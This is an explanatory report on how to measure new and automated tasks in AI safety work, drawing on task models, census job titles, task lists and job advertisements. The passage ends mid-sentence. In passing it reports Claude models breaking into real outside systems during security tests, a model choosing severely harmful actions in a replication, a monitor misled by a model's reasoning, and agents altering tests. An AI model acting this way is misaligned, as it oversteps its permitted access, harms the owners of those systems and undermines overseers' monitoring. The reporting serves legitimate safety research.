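# Measuring Task Creation and Task Automation in AI Safety Work

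## What counts as a created or an automated task

AI safety is the field that aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Its staff test how AI models behave, train them to behave better, guard against their misuse, and advise governments and companies on rules for them. AI tools now do some of what safety staff used to do by hand, but new models also create tasks that nobody had to do before. Measuring task creation and task automation means estimating the size of each change separately. Economists have done this for whole industries. No published study has yet done it for AI safety, so any estimate has to be pieced together from task lists, job advertisements, records of working time and AI use, and headcounts. None of these is much help without a clear rule for what counts as a new task and what counts as an automated one.

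### What safety staff do, and why job titles hide it

Safety work here means paid work, technical or not, meant to reduce risks from AI systems. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a task is a unit of work with a product, such as writing an evaluation or reviewing a transcript of a model's actions.

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes technical work ranging from experiments on current models to mathematical work on future ones. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings to explain its behavior in terms people can follow. Alignment training adjusts a model so that it acts as its developers intend. Security staff study attacks, including those AI systems could carry out. For example, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for a post at the UK government's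 AI Security Institute, lists designing hacking challenges that grade AI systems automatically. Governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports, according to MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work and interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the field in late 2025.

The boundaries of AI safety work are unclear. 80,000 Hours points out that much relevant research is not labeled "safety". A single job can also combine safety work with other work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has advertised for a research engineer to build a platform that evaluates both the capabilities and the safety of its models. Part of that job is safety work and part probably is not, and the job title doesn't show how much.

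Job titles can also stay the same while the work changes. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, an advertisement from April 2024, listed six representative projects. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, online in January 2026, repeated those six word for word and added seven areas of work, including assessing a model's alignment before release, building AI systems that speed up alignment research, and investigating whether models have welfare that matters morally. Counting either the titles or the six projects would show no change. The added areas suggest that the job had grown, but Anthropic may simply have described existing work more fully, so the comparison is a reason to investigate further rather than a measurement of task creation.

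### The task model

The standard way to think about created and automated tasks comes from labor economics. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a range of tasks, each of which can be done by people ("labor") or by machines and software ("capital"). The division of tasks between the two is what matters for workers.

The model places all the tasks in an industry on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*. The higher a task sits on the line, the greater the advantage of people over machines in doing it. Machines can do every task up to a point *I* on the line, and the model assumes that they do so more cheaply than people, so firms use them for those tasks. People do everything between *I* and *N*.

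Two kinds of technical change then move the two markers:

- Automation raises *I*. Machines take over tasks that people used to do.
- New labor-intensive tasks raise *N*. People gain tasks at the top of the line that did not exist before.

The line always has a length of one, so adding a new task at the top removes an old one from the bottom. Acemoglu and Restrepo fix the length to simplify the exposition and note that nothing major changes if the tasks run from 0 to *N* instead.

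The share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them, is the labor task content of production, written Γ. It feeds into the labor share, which is the part of income or spending that goes to people's pay and not to equipment, software or computing:

labor share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × ((*R*/*A*<sub>K</sub>) / (*W*/*A*<sub>L</sub>))<sup>1 − σ</sup>]

Here *W* is the wage, *R* is the cost of renting capital, and the two *A* terms are the general productivity of labor and capital. The symbol σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ equals 1, the price term drops out and the labor share is Γ, which then equals *N* − *I*. For other values of σ, prices also matter, but automation still lowers the labor share and new tasks still raise it.

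In an invented example with σ = 1, *N* = 10 and *I* = 9.4, people do the tasks from 9.4 to 10, so the labor share is 60%. If automation moves *I* up to 9.6, the labor share falls to 40%. If new tasks then move *N* up to 10.2, the share returns to 60%, so comparing only the starting and ending shares would miss both changes.

Three terms describe these movements. Displacement is the loss of human work when machines take over tasks that people used to do. Reinstatement is the gain in human work when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labor that arises because production has become cheaper and output has grown. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure labor demand by the total wage bill, which equals value added (roughly, the value of what the industry produces) multiplied by the labor share. They then write:

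- Effect of automation on labor demand = productivity effect + displacement effect
- Effect of new tasks on labor demand = productivity effect + reinstatement effect

In the second line both terms are positive, so new tasks always raise the demand for labor. In the first line the terms have opposite signs, so the demand for labor can rise or fall. In the example above, the fall in the labor share from 60% to 40% leaves the wage bill unchanged only if value added grows by half. Large cost savings can produce that much growth. Technologies that replace people but are barely better or cheaper cannot. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. A tool that did a safety researcher's task slightly more cheaply, and no better, would also be a so-so technology.

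Some technical improvements neither create nor automate a task. When better software replaces older software in a task machines already do, no task moves from people to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a "deepening of automation". For example, a safety team that replaces an automatic filter with a more accurate one has not automated another task. Technology that makes people more productive at everything they do also doesn't change how tasks are divided between people and machines.

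Whether a task counts as created or automated depends largely on how finely someone divides the work. Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to draft test questions and then corrects them. If "write an evaluation" is one task, the researcher still does it, only faster, and nothing has been automated. If drafting and correcting are separate tasks, AI has automated the drafting, and correcting machine drafts may count as a new task. Both descriptions are accurate, so results are comparable only if they use a fixed task list, applied in the same way at every date.

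### Three developments that all look like new work

Only a new task for people counts as reinstatement. A safety team that says AI has brought it new work may instead mean that it is doing much more of an old task, or that AI is doing something nobody did before.

External review of developers' risk reports is a good candidate for a new human task. In March 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, working from an unredacted copy. In May it published a review of another Anthropic report, on risks from AI that automates research and development, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk was very low. Nobody could do this task before developers wrote such reports. It now recurs, and more than one organization does it. The AI Security Institute's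 2026 advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* lists reviewing companies' risk assessments and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) among the possible duties. If reviewers later hand the reading or the drafting to AI, those parts will stop counting as reinstatement.

Doing more of an existing task does not count as task creation. Safety researchers have long written questions that test a model's reasoning, and both of Anthropic's alignment job advertisements ask for people who can write scripts and prompts to produce such questions efficiently. When a task becomes this easy, teams tend to want more of it. The resulting change in human hours is a volume effect, meaning the change that comes from doing more or less of an existing task, whoever does it. Volume can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a larger grant, so the volume effect differs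 from the productivity effect.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions at ten minutes each, which takes about 167 hours. AI then cuts the human time to one minute per question. At the old volume, the team would save 150 hours, and that is displacement. If the team now produces 20,000 questions, the extra 19,000 add about 317 hours, and that is the volume effect. Total human time has doubled to 333 hours even though AI does nine-tenths of the work on each question, and the team has no new task. Had it stopped at 5,000 questions, total time would have fallen by half. (The split depends on the order of calculation. Pricing the extra questions at the old ten minutes makes both effects far larger, though the total is the same, so anyone who reports such figures should state the order.)

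Economists make a similar distinction in data on the whole workforce. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) define new work as job titles that appear for the first time in the US Census Bureau's list of occupations. "Artificial Intelligence Specialist" was added in the 2000 edition and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. They find that younger and more educated workers are more likely to do new work, and that it pays more than existing work in the same detailed occupation and industry. They attribute the higher pay to scarce expertise. These findings are evidence that new work differs in kind from additional existing work. Their method would be hard to use on AI safety because the Census Bureau adds a title only once enough people report it, and a field this small could create and lose many tasks before that happened.

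Finally, AI can do a new task from the start. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. To look for more cases, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. At one minute per transcript, the review would have taken a person more than 75 working years. Staff had not done this work before, so they neither lost nor gained any. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention such cases in a footnote, giving "automated detection" as an example, but set them aside. In AI safety they may be too common to ignore. A count of new tasks that includes them will overstate the gain to people.

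The transcript review is also a borderline case. Reading transcripts for bad behavior is an old task, so on a list that contains only "review transcripts", the scan would count as an enormous increase in volume, with AI doing nearly all of the added work. On a more detailed list, it would count as a new task. The review itself is not reinstatement under either reading, but that conclusion does not extend to the human work that came out of the same incidents. METR agreed to investigate them independently, at first for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and transcripts.

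### Where new tasks come from

New AI behavior is the most direct cause of task creation. The AI Security Institute's advertisement is for a team that studies, among other things, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. There was little to study until models could do this. Similarly, Anthropic's incidents led the company to build a kind of security exercise it had never run before, one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In that replication of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious one, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Tests like this need to be designed, interpreted and updated, and people do at least some of that work.

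Another cause is the need to check what AI produces. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) describes such jobs in workplaces that use generative AI, from tedious review of machine-written content to skilled work interpreting and troubleshooting it. The AI Security Institute wants applicants who can supervise AI agents while verifying the quality of the work. Interviewees told MATS Research that experienced engineers spot and correct badly designed AI code, while junior ones often accept it. AI can do some of the checking too, but not reliably. Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's own reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation.

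Checking AI's work is hard to classify. People do it because AI has taken over work a person used to do, so it makes sense only when counted alongside that loss. If AI writes a program that used to take a person eight hours, and the person now spends three hours reviewing it, human work has fallen by five hours. It is also debatable whether the review is a new task. Engineers reviewed each other's code long before AI wrote any, so unless reviewing AI code takes a different method or skill, it looks more like a larger amount of an existing task.

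Laws and money can create tasks without any change in AI. Autor and colleagues trace some new work to surges in demand at particular places and times, including the building of factories in the Second World War. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* concludes that public policy can cause new work to emerge. In AI safety, a legal duty to commission an outside audit would create auditing tasks even if models stopped improving. But most new money probably pays for more people to do existing tasks, which is a volume effect. The causes also overlap. If a government funds the study of evaluation awareness because the behavior has appeared, the new task depends on both the funding and the behavior. Recording the cause is still useful because tasks created by a grant can disappear when it ends.

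### Why rising employment does not settle the question

Growth in the number of safety staff does not show that AI is creating more work than it takes away. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that lower costs may raise demand enough for employment in an industry to expand even as AI makes its workers more productive. In that case employment grows without any new tasks. Employment can also grow with neither new tasks nor automation, as when a funder doubles a team's budget so that twenty people do what ten did before.

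Employment also depends on how many people an organization can take on. The organizations that MATS Research interviewed were short of senior staff to supervise newcomers, and some large ones had internal limits on headcount. Such a team may have many new tasks but nobody to do them, so its headcount will not reflect those tasks.

A flat headcount is no more informative. If AI takes over tasks worth four full-time posts in a team of ten, and new tasks worth four full-time posts appear, the team still has ten people but 40% of its work has changed. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement and reinstatement across the US economy between 1947 and 1987 were both sizeable and almost exactly equal.

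## Building a dated list of safety tasks

When a team's headcount stays flat, finding out what changed inside it requires knowing which tasks people did at the start, which they do now, and when each one began or stopped. A dated task list records this by giving every task an entry date and, if people no longer do it, an exit date. The other methods depend on such a list, because researchers can identify a new task in a job advertisement or timesheet only by comparing it with an earlier record. Nobody appears to have published a dated task list for AI safety. Economists have built something similar for the whole US workforce from job titles, and their work shows what makes the task difficult.

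### New job titles in the US census

The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their job in their own words. Its staff assign each answer to an occupation using an index of roughly 30,000 titles, which the bureau updates from time to time. Comparing an old edition of the index with a newer one shows which kinds of work have become common enough to need a title.

In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, Lin (2011) introduced this way of measuring new work and found that such work tends to appear in cities that already have many college graduates and a variety of industries. Lin compared two pairs of editions of the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1965 with 1977, and 1977 with 1991) and one pair of census indexes (1990 with 2000).

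The main problem was that a new category does not always mean new work. Between 1960 and 1970, for example, the Census Bureau put lawyers and judges in separate occupations because employment was growing, though neither job was new. Lin therefore used individual titles, which are much narrower than occupations, and excluded those that the agencies' own tables listed as only renamed or recoded. For the 1991 edition, this removed 310 titles that had looked new.

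In the working-paper version of the article, Lin (2009) counted 1,152 new titles out of 12,695 in 1977, 830 out of 12,741 in 1991, and 840 out of 30,900 in 2000. The share of new titles fell from about 9% to under 3%, but part of that fall comes from a change of source, so the figures do not show a trend. The counts also depend on the screening method. A second procedure found only 89 new titles in the 1991 edition instead of 830, although the two procedures nearly agreed for 2000. Lin's conclusions about cities hold with either set of lists, so comparisons between places can apparently be reliable even when the total is far off. A study of AI safety, however, would need an accurate total.

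Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, extended the comparison to census indexes from 1930 to 2018. They used software to match titles despite small differences in wording (fuzzy matching), then checked the results extensively by hand. They kept a title only if it added a specialization, a method or tool, or a professional or educational requirement. For example, they excluded "Software applications developer" because the index already contained "Software developer".

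They estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the bureau had added since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. Like Lin, they assumed that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, then 5% of its workers do new work. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues checked this assumption against the job descriptions that people had written in census surveys between 2011 and 2023. Counting titles implied that about one worker in three was in a job introduced since 1970, but the figure based on workers' own descriptions was 18.3%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers treated doubtful matches as existing work. The number of new tasks on a safety list could similarly overstate how much work is new, since a team might add ten tasks that each take an hour a month.

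To study what causes new titles, the 2024 paper linked occupations to US patents issued between 1920 and 2018. The researchers converted the text of patents and job descriptions into sets of numbers that represent meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers, and kept the closest 15% of matches in each decade. They did this in two ways:

- Matching patents to descriptions of workers' tasks picked out automation, meaning inventions that could replace labor. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched mail handlers.
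- Matching patents to job titles, which say more about what an occupation produces, picked out augmentation, meaning inventions that could make the output more valuable. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians.

A 10% increase in an occupation's exposure to augmentation patents went with a 1.8% faster rate of new titles over a decade. Automation patents did not predict new titles once the researchers had taken augmentation into account. However, the same occupations tended to receive both kinds of patent, with a correlation of 0.74 between 1980 and 2018, perhaps partly because the two kinds are hard to tell apart. Evidence that AI is automating a safety job is therefore a poor guide to whether the job is also gaining tasks, and a study has to look for automation and new tasks separately. Patents would probably be of little use here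 because safety methods mostly appear in research papers and company reports, but a study could try the same text matching on those.

The census index has several weaknesses that a safety list would need to avoid. One is that it adds new titles late. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as airplane inventor in the 1910 census, but the index did not include "Airplane designer" until 1950. Staff refer a title to managers only after it has turned up several times, and the managers then decide whether it is distinct and common enough to include. The bureau also updates the index irregularly. It added few titles in 1990 and 2010, apparently for administrative reasons, so Autor and colleagues had to merge those editions with the ones that followed.

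The index's most serious weakness for measuring automation is that it can show when work appears but not when it disappears, because the bureau does not systematically remove titles that have fallen out of use.

An entry date is also more useful than a label of "new" because it lets researchers check whether the value of new expertise fades over time. The 2026 paper found that people in job titles from 2000–2018 earned about 5% more than comparable workers in jobs that existed by 1970. The premium was under 2% for titles from 1980–2000 and absent for those from the 1970s. The data cannot show whether the older titles once paid more too, but the pattern fits the idea that new expertise loses its scarcity value as it spreads.

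### A task list for AI research

Job titles are only a proxy for tasks. The US government's O*NET database lists tasks for about 1,000 occupations, but the entries are too broad to show change in a small field. For example, one task listed for computer and information research scientists is, roughly, to analyze problems and develop solutions that involve computers. That description would fit a safety researcher's work equally well before and after almost any change in it.

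Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) uses this example to argue for a much narrower list. Epoch AI is a research organization that studies trends in AI, and its proposal covers research at companies developing the most advanced models. The first version sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories that follow the stages of research. For example, the category for running things includes monitoring training runs, maintaining computing clusters and keeping models available to users. The list came from a literature review and brainstorming, and Epoch AI has asked AI researchers to correct it. Because it describes research inside companies, it would not cover most governance work.

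Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasionally helps, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task while a person mostly drives |
| 3 | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

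Repeating the ratings would show how the share of automated tasks changes over time. For now, the ratings are the compilers' own judgments, which Epoch AI calls "quite subjective". Epoch AI suggests that others could use the list to survey researchers about how much AI helps with each task, or to sort records of AI use by task.

The proposal is less well suited to recording new tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that new tasks may appear and that a list based on current human work could miss whatever future AI systems do differently. It plans to add missing tasks, sharpen the descriptions and re-rate the list as AI improves. But unless each addition has a date and a reason, nobody will be able to tell later whether the task was new or the first version had overlooked it. Adding six overlooked tasks to a list of sixty would then look like 10% growth.

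Epoch AI's rule is to split a task if its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. This makes sense for forecasting, since a single rating for a half-automated task hides the difference between its parts. But if the compilers reapply the rule for each new edition, they will tend to split tasks where AI has made progress, and some of the pieces will look like new work. Applying the rule once, at the start, would be safer for a dated list.

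### A procedure for safety work

A list for AI safety could borrow from both approaches. The procedure below is a proposal that nobody has yet tested on safety work.

The first step is to collect descriptions of duties for each year from sources such as job advertisements, evaluation reports, research agendas and training materials. Extracting duties from job advertisements takes some care. The sources should come from the same organizations every year. If an organization joins the sample in the third year, tasks it has done for a decade will look new. Lin's change of source between 1991 and 2000 caused a similar problem.

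Compilers then rewrite each duty in a standard form with one action and one object, such as "review transcripts of a model's actions", and compare it with the previous edition. Software can suggest matches, but people need to check them. When Autor and colleagues used GPT-4o to label which new job titles were linked to technology, they had people check a random sample and found 95% agreement. Deciding whether a safety task is new is harder, so agreement may be lower, but a similar check would still be useful. Compilers should also search older documents for every candidate, because an organization may have done the work for years before describing it. For the same reason, an entry dated 2025 means that the task existed by 2025, not necessarily that it began that year.

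A candidate counts as a new task only if it has a new object or a new action:

- A new object is a kind of thing that nobody in the earlier edition worked on. It has to be a new kind, because otherwise every model release would create a fresh set of testing tasks.
- A new action is something people did not previously do to that object and that takes a different method or skill.

A task does not count as new just because it has a new name or uses a new tool. This test is stricter than the one in the 2024 paper, which accepted titles that added a tool. Under that looser rule, a researcher who began drafting test questions with AI would appear to have gained a task. The two tests otherwise give similar results. "Solar photovoltaic electrician", a title from 2018 that Autor and colleagues count as new, also passes here because solar installations are a new object for electricians, while "software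 applications developer" fails both tests.

Two coders should apply the test independently, without seeing each other's answers, and then discuss the cases on which they differ. They should publish how often they agreed before the discussion. Simple percentages are misleading here because most candidates will not be new. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 candidates as new, and give the same answer on 90 of the 100. That sounds good, but they agree on only 5 of the 15 candidates that at least one of them called new. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for agreement by chance:

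κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the coders had answered at random with the same overall frequencies. In the example, *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.90 and *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa this low, the coders probably need a clearer rule before anyone relies on their count.

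It also helps to require some sign that a task recurs, such as its appearance in two organizations or two successive years. The Census Bureau applies such a threshold to job titles, but a safety list needs a much lower one. Tasks seen only once can go on a provisional list and keep their original date if they turn up again.

Finally, compilers record who does each task. Epoch AI's scale would work for this, with a new rating in each edition. A task that AI has done from the start stays on the list but does not count as new work for people. When people stop doing a task, the list should give the date and the reason. AI may have taken over the task, the organization may no longer need it, or it may have become part of another task. Only the first is displacement. Job advertisements leave out a lot, so when a duty disappears from one, compilers should ask the team about it before recording that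 people have stopped doing it.

### Three cases

The following verdicts show how the test works, assuming a first edition for 2023 and a later one for 2026. Coders working from actual documents might reach different verdicts.

**Monitoring a model's written reasoning.** Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. People or other AI systems can read this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Reviewing a model's answers and actions is an old task, but monitoring its reasoning is a separate task because the material reviewed is different. It counts as new if nobody in the 2023 documents did it. Researchers may have experimented with written reasoning before any team monitored it routinely, so coders would need to treat the experiments and the monitoring as separate tasks.

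This does not show how much work people have gained. With millions of transcripts, AI has to do most of the reading, while people design the monitor and examine what it flags. The list might therefore include a new task rated 4 from its first year. A rating of 5 seems premature, because Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the company's most serious security incident.

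**Reviewing AI-written research code** does not qualify as a new task, because research code is an old object and reviewing it is an old action, whoever wrote the code. Any growth in this task is a volume effect. A reviewer might also read the record of an AI agent's actions to find out whether it altered the tests its code had to pass. If no such agents were in use in 2023, that record is a new object, and examining it would be a separate candidate.

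Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Security staff did this to computer networks long before chatbots were common. Whether red-teaming a chatbot counts as a new task depends partly on the starting year. It would count as new compared with a list of security tasks from 2010, because both the target and the method are different (the attacker writes persuasive text instead of exploiting faults in code), but not compared with a list of safety tasks from 2023, when safety teams were already doing it. The first edition of the list can only date it as "2023 or earlier", so anyone who wants to count it as a created task has to collect older documents.

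### How a finer list produces more new tasks

The three cases show how much the level of detail matters. The entries below are invented for illustration, and each verdict compares 2026 with 2023.

| Case | Broad list | Medium list | Fine list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Review model behavior (old) | Monitor a model's written reasoning (new) | Look for plans to deceive (new); look for signs that the model suspects a test (new); compare the reasoning with the actions (new) |
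| Research code | Check research work (old) | Review research code (old) | Check that code does what the researcher asked (old); check the record of an AI agent's actions (new); check for changes the agent made to tests (new) |
| Chatbot attacks | Attack a system to find weaknesses (old) | Red-team a chatbot (old) | Attack with a single message (old); attack over a long conversation (old); attack through live speech (new) |
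| New tasks | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 9 |

The work is the same in each column, but the share of new tasks rises from zero to two-thirds as the entries get finer. A compiler could therefore choose the level of detail that supports a preferred conclusion about how much work AI creates for safety staff. Even a compiler with no preference might write finer entries for recent work, because people usually describe it in more detail than work they have done for years.

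Compilers can remove much of this freedom by setting the level of detail in a written rule before reading any of the later documents. For example, the rule might require each entry to be a piece of work that one person could hand to another, that has its own product, and that takes up at least 2% of someone's working year. Looking for plans to deceive would usually fail this rule because the same person checks for other misconduct while reading the same text. If the compilers later need a finer division, they should make it in every earlier edition too, and search the old documents for each part.

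A list fixed at a broad level of detail can miss real change for years, especially when an old task slowly becomes a different one under the same description. It therefore makes sense to publish the count at two levels of detail and check whether both support the same conclusion. In the table they do not, which would be a good reason to avoid any claim about the number of new tasks.

Weighting tasks by the time they take also helps. Suppose a team spends 1,000 hours a year on everything in the table, including 100 hours on written reasoning, 30 on the two new code checks and 20 on attacks through speech. New tasks account for 15% of the team's hours on the fine list, 10% on the medium list and none on the broad one. These shares differ much less than the task counts do, because splitting a new task into three adds no hours. The remaining gap comes from new work that the broader lists count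 as part of old tasks.

Compilers could also let other people regroup the entries. Lin put the lists of new titles online, along with much of the analysis code, so other researchers can apply their own definitions. A safety list would also need to include the wording of the original duties, because readers cannot divide the final entries any further without it.

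## Reading job advertisements for changes in safety work

Job advertisements supply a lot of the dated evidence that a task list needs. Each one describes the work an employer wanted at a known time, so comparing advertisements from different years can show which tasks became more or less common. The method is to collect postings, remove duplicates, separate duties from requirements, match the duties to the task list, and calculate the share of postings that mention each task in each year. Economists have applied versions of this method to millions of advertisements. For AI safety, the largest analysis so far covers 3,654 postings, but it counts broad skills instead of tasks.

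### Deciding which postings to collect

The definition of a safety job can affect the results more than any later step. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had the same problem defining "AI jobs". Some researchers select whole occupations, which includes many people who never work on AI, while others select every posting that mentions a skill from a list, which includes people who only use AI tools. CSET now counts only jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, such as a project manager on a team building one, but not a cloud database administrator.

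*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) applies this definition to job postings. Experts read the titles and duties in 1,023 US postings and labeled 230 of them as AI development. They counted a job if it clearly contributed to building AI, or if it might contribute and clearly needed technical AI knowledge. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rules, some based on keywords and some on prompts to a language model, to give provisional labels to 50,000 postings. They used those labels to train a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) and ran it on 484.6 million postings from January 2010 to February 2026.

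The classifier found about 1.6 million AI development postings, while CSET's earlier method, based on occupations, found 80 million in the same data. Job titles would also have been a poor way to identify these postings, since only 52% of postings for data scientists were classified as AI development.

In a test on 108 postings that people had labeled by hand, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly included seven other postings. Its accuracy was 92%, but that doesn't show how many of the 1.6 million postings it selected from the full dataset are correct, because AI development jobs made up 42% of the test and only about 0.3% of the full dataset. If the classifier wrongly selected just one in a thousand of the other postings, about 480,000 of the 1.6 million would be errors. Safety jobs are probably rarer still, so anyone who builds a classifier for them should hand-check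 a random sample of the postings it selects. If there are only a few thousand, people could read them all.

A safety version of CSET's rule might depend on whether the job contributes directly to reducing risks from AI and whether it needs knowledge specific to that work. An accountant at a safety nonprofit would be a borderline case. Coders can include or exclude such jobs, as long as they write the decision down and apply it to every year.

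As with the task list, the sources have to stay the same every year. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, studied 752.6 million advertisements from five Chinese recruitment platforms. The yearly number rose from 30 million in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly because more jobs appeared and partly because the data covered more of each platform. The researchers could not separate the two causes, so they compared shares within each platform rather than raw counts. A safety study could similarly follow the careers pages of a fixed group of organizations. It would need to save the full text and date of each posting, because employers often take advertisements down after filling the job.

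### Removing duplicates and separating duties from requirements

Employers often reuse the same text in job postings. After Chen and colleagues removed differences in formatting and punctuation, their 752.6 million postings contained only 116 million distinct descriptions. They still counted every posting in most results, because the same text posted in thirty cities is thirty separate offers to job seekers. This choice affected their estimate of how much faster occupations lost postings when language models could do more of their tasks. The slope was −1.33 when they counted every posting and −1.76 when they counted each description once.

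Some organizations advertise one safety job several times, and others use one advertisement to hire several people. A study of tasks would probably do better to count each vacancy once a year, however often the employer reposts it, and to record the number of openings if the advertisement gives one.

The next step is to separate tasks, such as "design tests of a model's hacking ability", from requirements, such as "five years of Python experience". Chen and colleagues compiled separate lists of 44,479 tasks and 20,721 requirements because the two can change for different reasons. They cite earlier research showing that employers raise their requirements when workers are plentiful and lower them when workers are scarce, even for the same job at the same firm. A safety team may therefore start asking for more experience without having created a task.

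Researchers should also remove text about the employer. If a company's standard introduction mentions AI safety, for example, a simple keyword search would count its advertisements for cooks as safety work.

Language models can extract the duties, but they may divide them more finely than people do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) used a model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job advertisements. In a sample of 200, the model found an average of 12 tasks per description and a human reviewer found 8. If people read the 2023 advertisements and a model read those from 2026, the number of tasks per job would appear to grow by half. The same model, with the same instructions, should process the advertisements from every year.

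### Matching duties to the task list

Different employers describe the same task in different words. Chen and colleagues found 797 versions of "maintain client relationships". They used software to group phrases with similar meanings, then had a language model judge roughly 520,000 doubtful pairs. Some phrases look alike but describe different tasks, such as "equipment maintenance" and "client maintenance".

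Small differences in wording can make many tasks appear to have changed when they have not. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) compared task statements from successive releases of an occupational database. Ignoring capital letters, punctuation, common words and word endings reduced the number of distinct statements from 134,897 to 98,937. The researchers then used software to find the 25 closest matches for each remaining task and reviewed these by hand for common patterns. In some cases a task seemed to have disappeared because a broader statement had absorbed it.

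Automatic matching makes mistakes even with ordinary jobs. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, built free software that matches sentences in job advertisements to the US government's list of tasks, and used it on 155 million postings. In their example of a barista advertisement, the software correctly identified serving drinks and restocking shelves. It also returned "Determine packaging requirements", although the advertisement does not mention packaging, and missed cleaning the espresso machine and taking payments.

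Errors like these are especially harmful when the aim is to find new tasks. A program that always picks the closest entry will assign a new duty to an old task, so the new task will never show up. It is safer to set a minimum similarity and send everything below it to the two coders, who can apply the test for new tasks described earlier. Once they have settled the list, the software should search every year again, including those before anyone noticed the new tasks.

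### Calculating shares, gains and losses

The simplest measure is the share of a year's postings that mention a task:

*s*<sub>k,t</sub> = postings in year *t* that mention task *k* / all postings in year *t*

A task's share of listed items depends on how many items employers list. Anthropic's alignment advertisement grew from six listed items in 2024 to thirteen in 2026, so each original project fell from one-sixth of the items to one-thirteenth, though the company had dropped none of them. The share of postings that mention each original project would not change. However, longer advertisements mention more tasks, which raises the share of postings for many tasks at once. A study should report both measures and check whether advertisements are getting longer. Neither measure shows how many hours a task takes.

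Adding up the changes for all tasks would let gains cancel losses. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, avoided this by measuring gains and losses separately. They worked with skills, but the same calculation works for tasks:

- Gains = Σ<sub>k</sub> max(*s*<sub>k,2</sub> − *s*<sub>k,1</sub>, 0)
- Losses = Σ<sub>k</sub> max(*s*<sub>k,1</sub> − *s*<sub>k,2</sub>, 0)

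Here 1 is the earlier period and 2 is the later one. If one task rises from 10% to 30% of postings and another falls from 40% to 25%, the gain is 20 percentage points and the loss is 15. Reporting only the net change of 5 points would hide most of this movement.

Acemoglu and colleagues applied this to US online vacancies from 2010 to 2018. They used the occupations each workplace hired for at the start to estimate its exposure to AI, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do. In their simplest comparison, workplaces with one standard deviation more exposure had 0.83 more lost skill mentions per vacancy (the average was 4.70) and 0.95 more gained ones (the average was 6.30).

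When they compared workplaces in the same firm, the link with losses remained but the link with gains almost disappeared. They suggest the new skills may have appeared throughout the firm or at its headquarters. A safety study should therefore look for new tasks across the organization, not only in the team that has started using AI.

These results should not be applied directly to AI safety. The data end in 2018, before modern chatbots, and the researchers left out the information and professional services industries, where many safety employers would probably fall. Their measure of gains also includes old skills that employers mentioned more often. With a dated task list, researchers can split the gains into tasks added after the first year and tasks already listed. Only the added tasks are candidates for reinstatement, and gains in the others may reflect a volume effect.

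### Separating changes within jobs from changes in the mix of jobs

A task can become more common in advertisements because existing kinds of job now include it, or because employers are advertising more of the jobs that always included it. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, used a formula to separate the two. Adapted to the share of postings that mention a task, it is:

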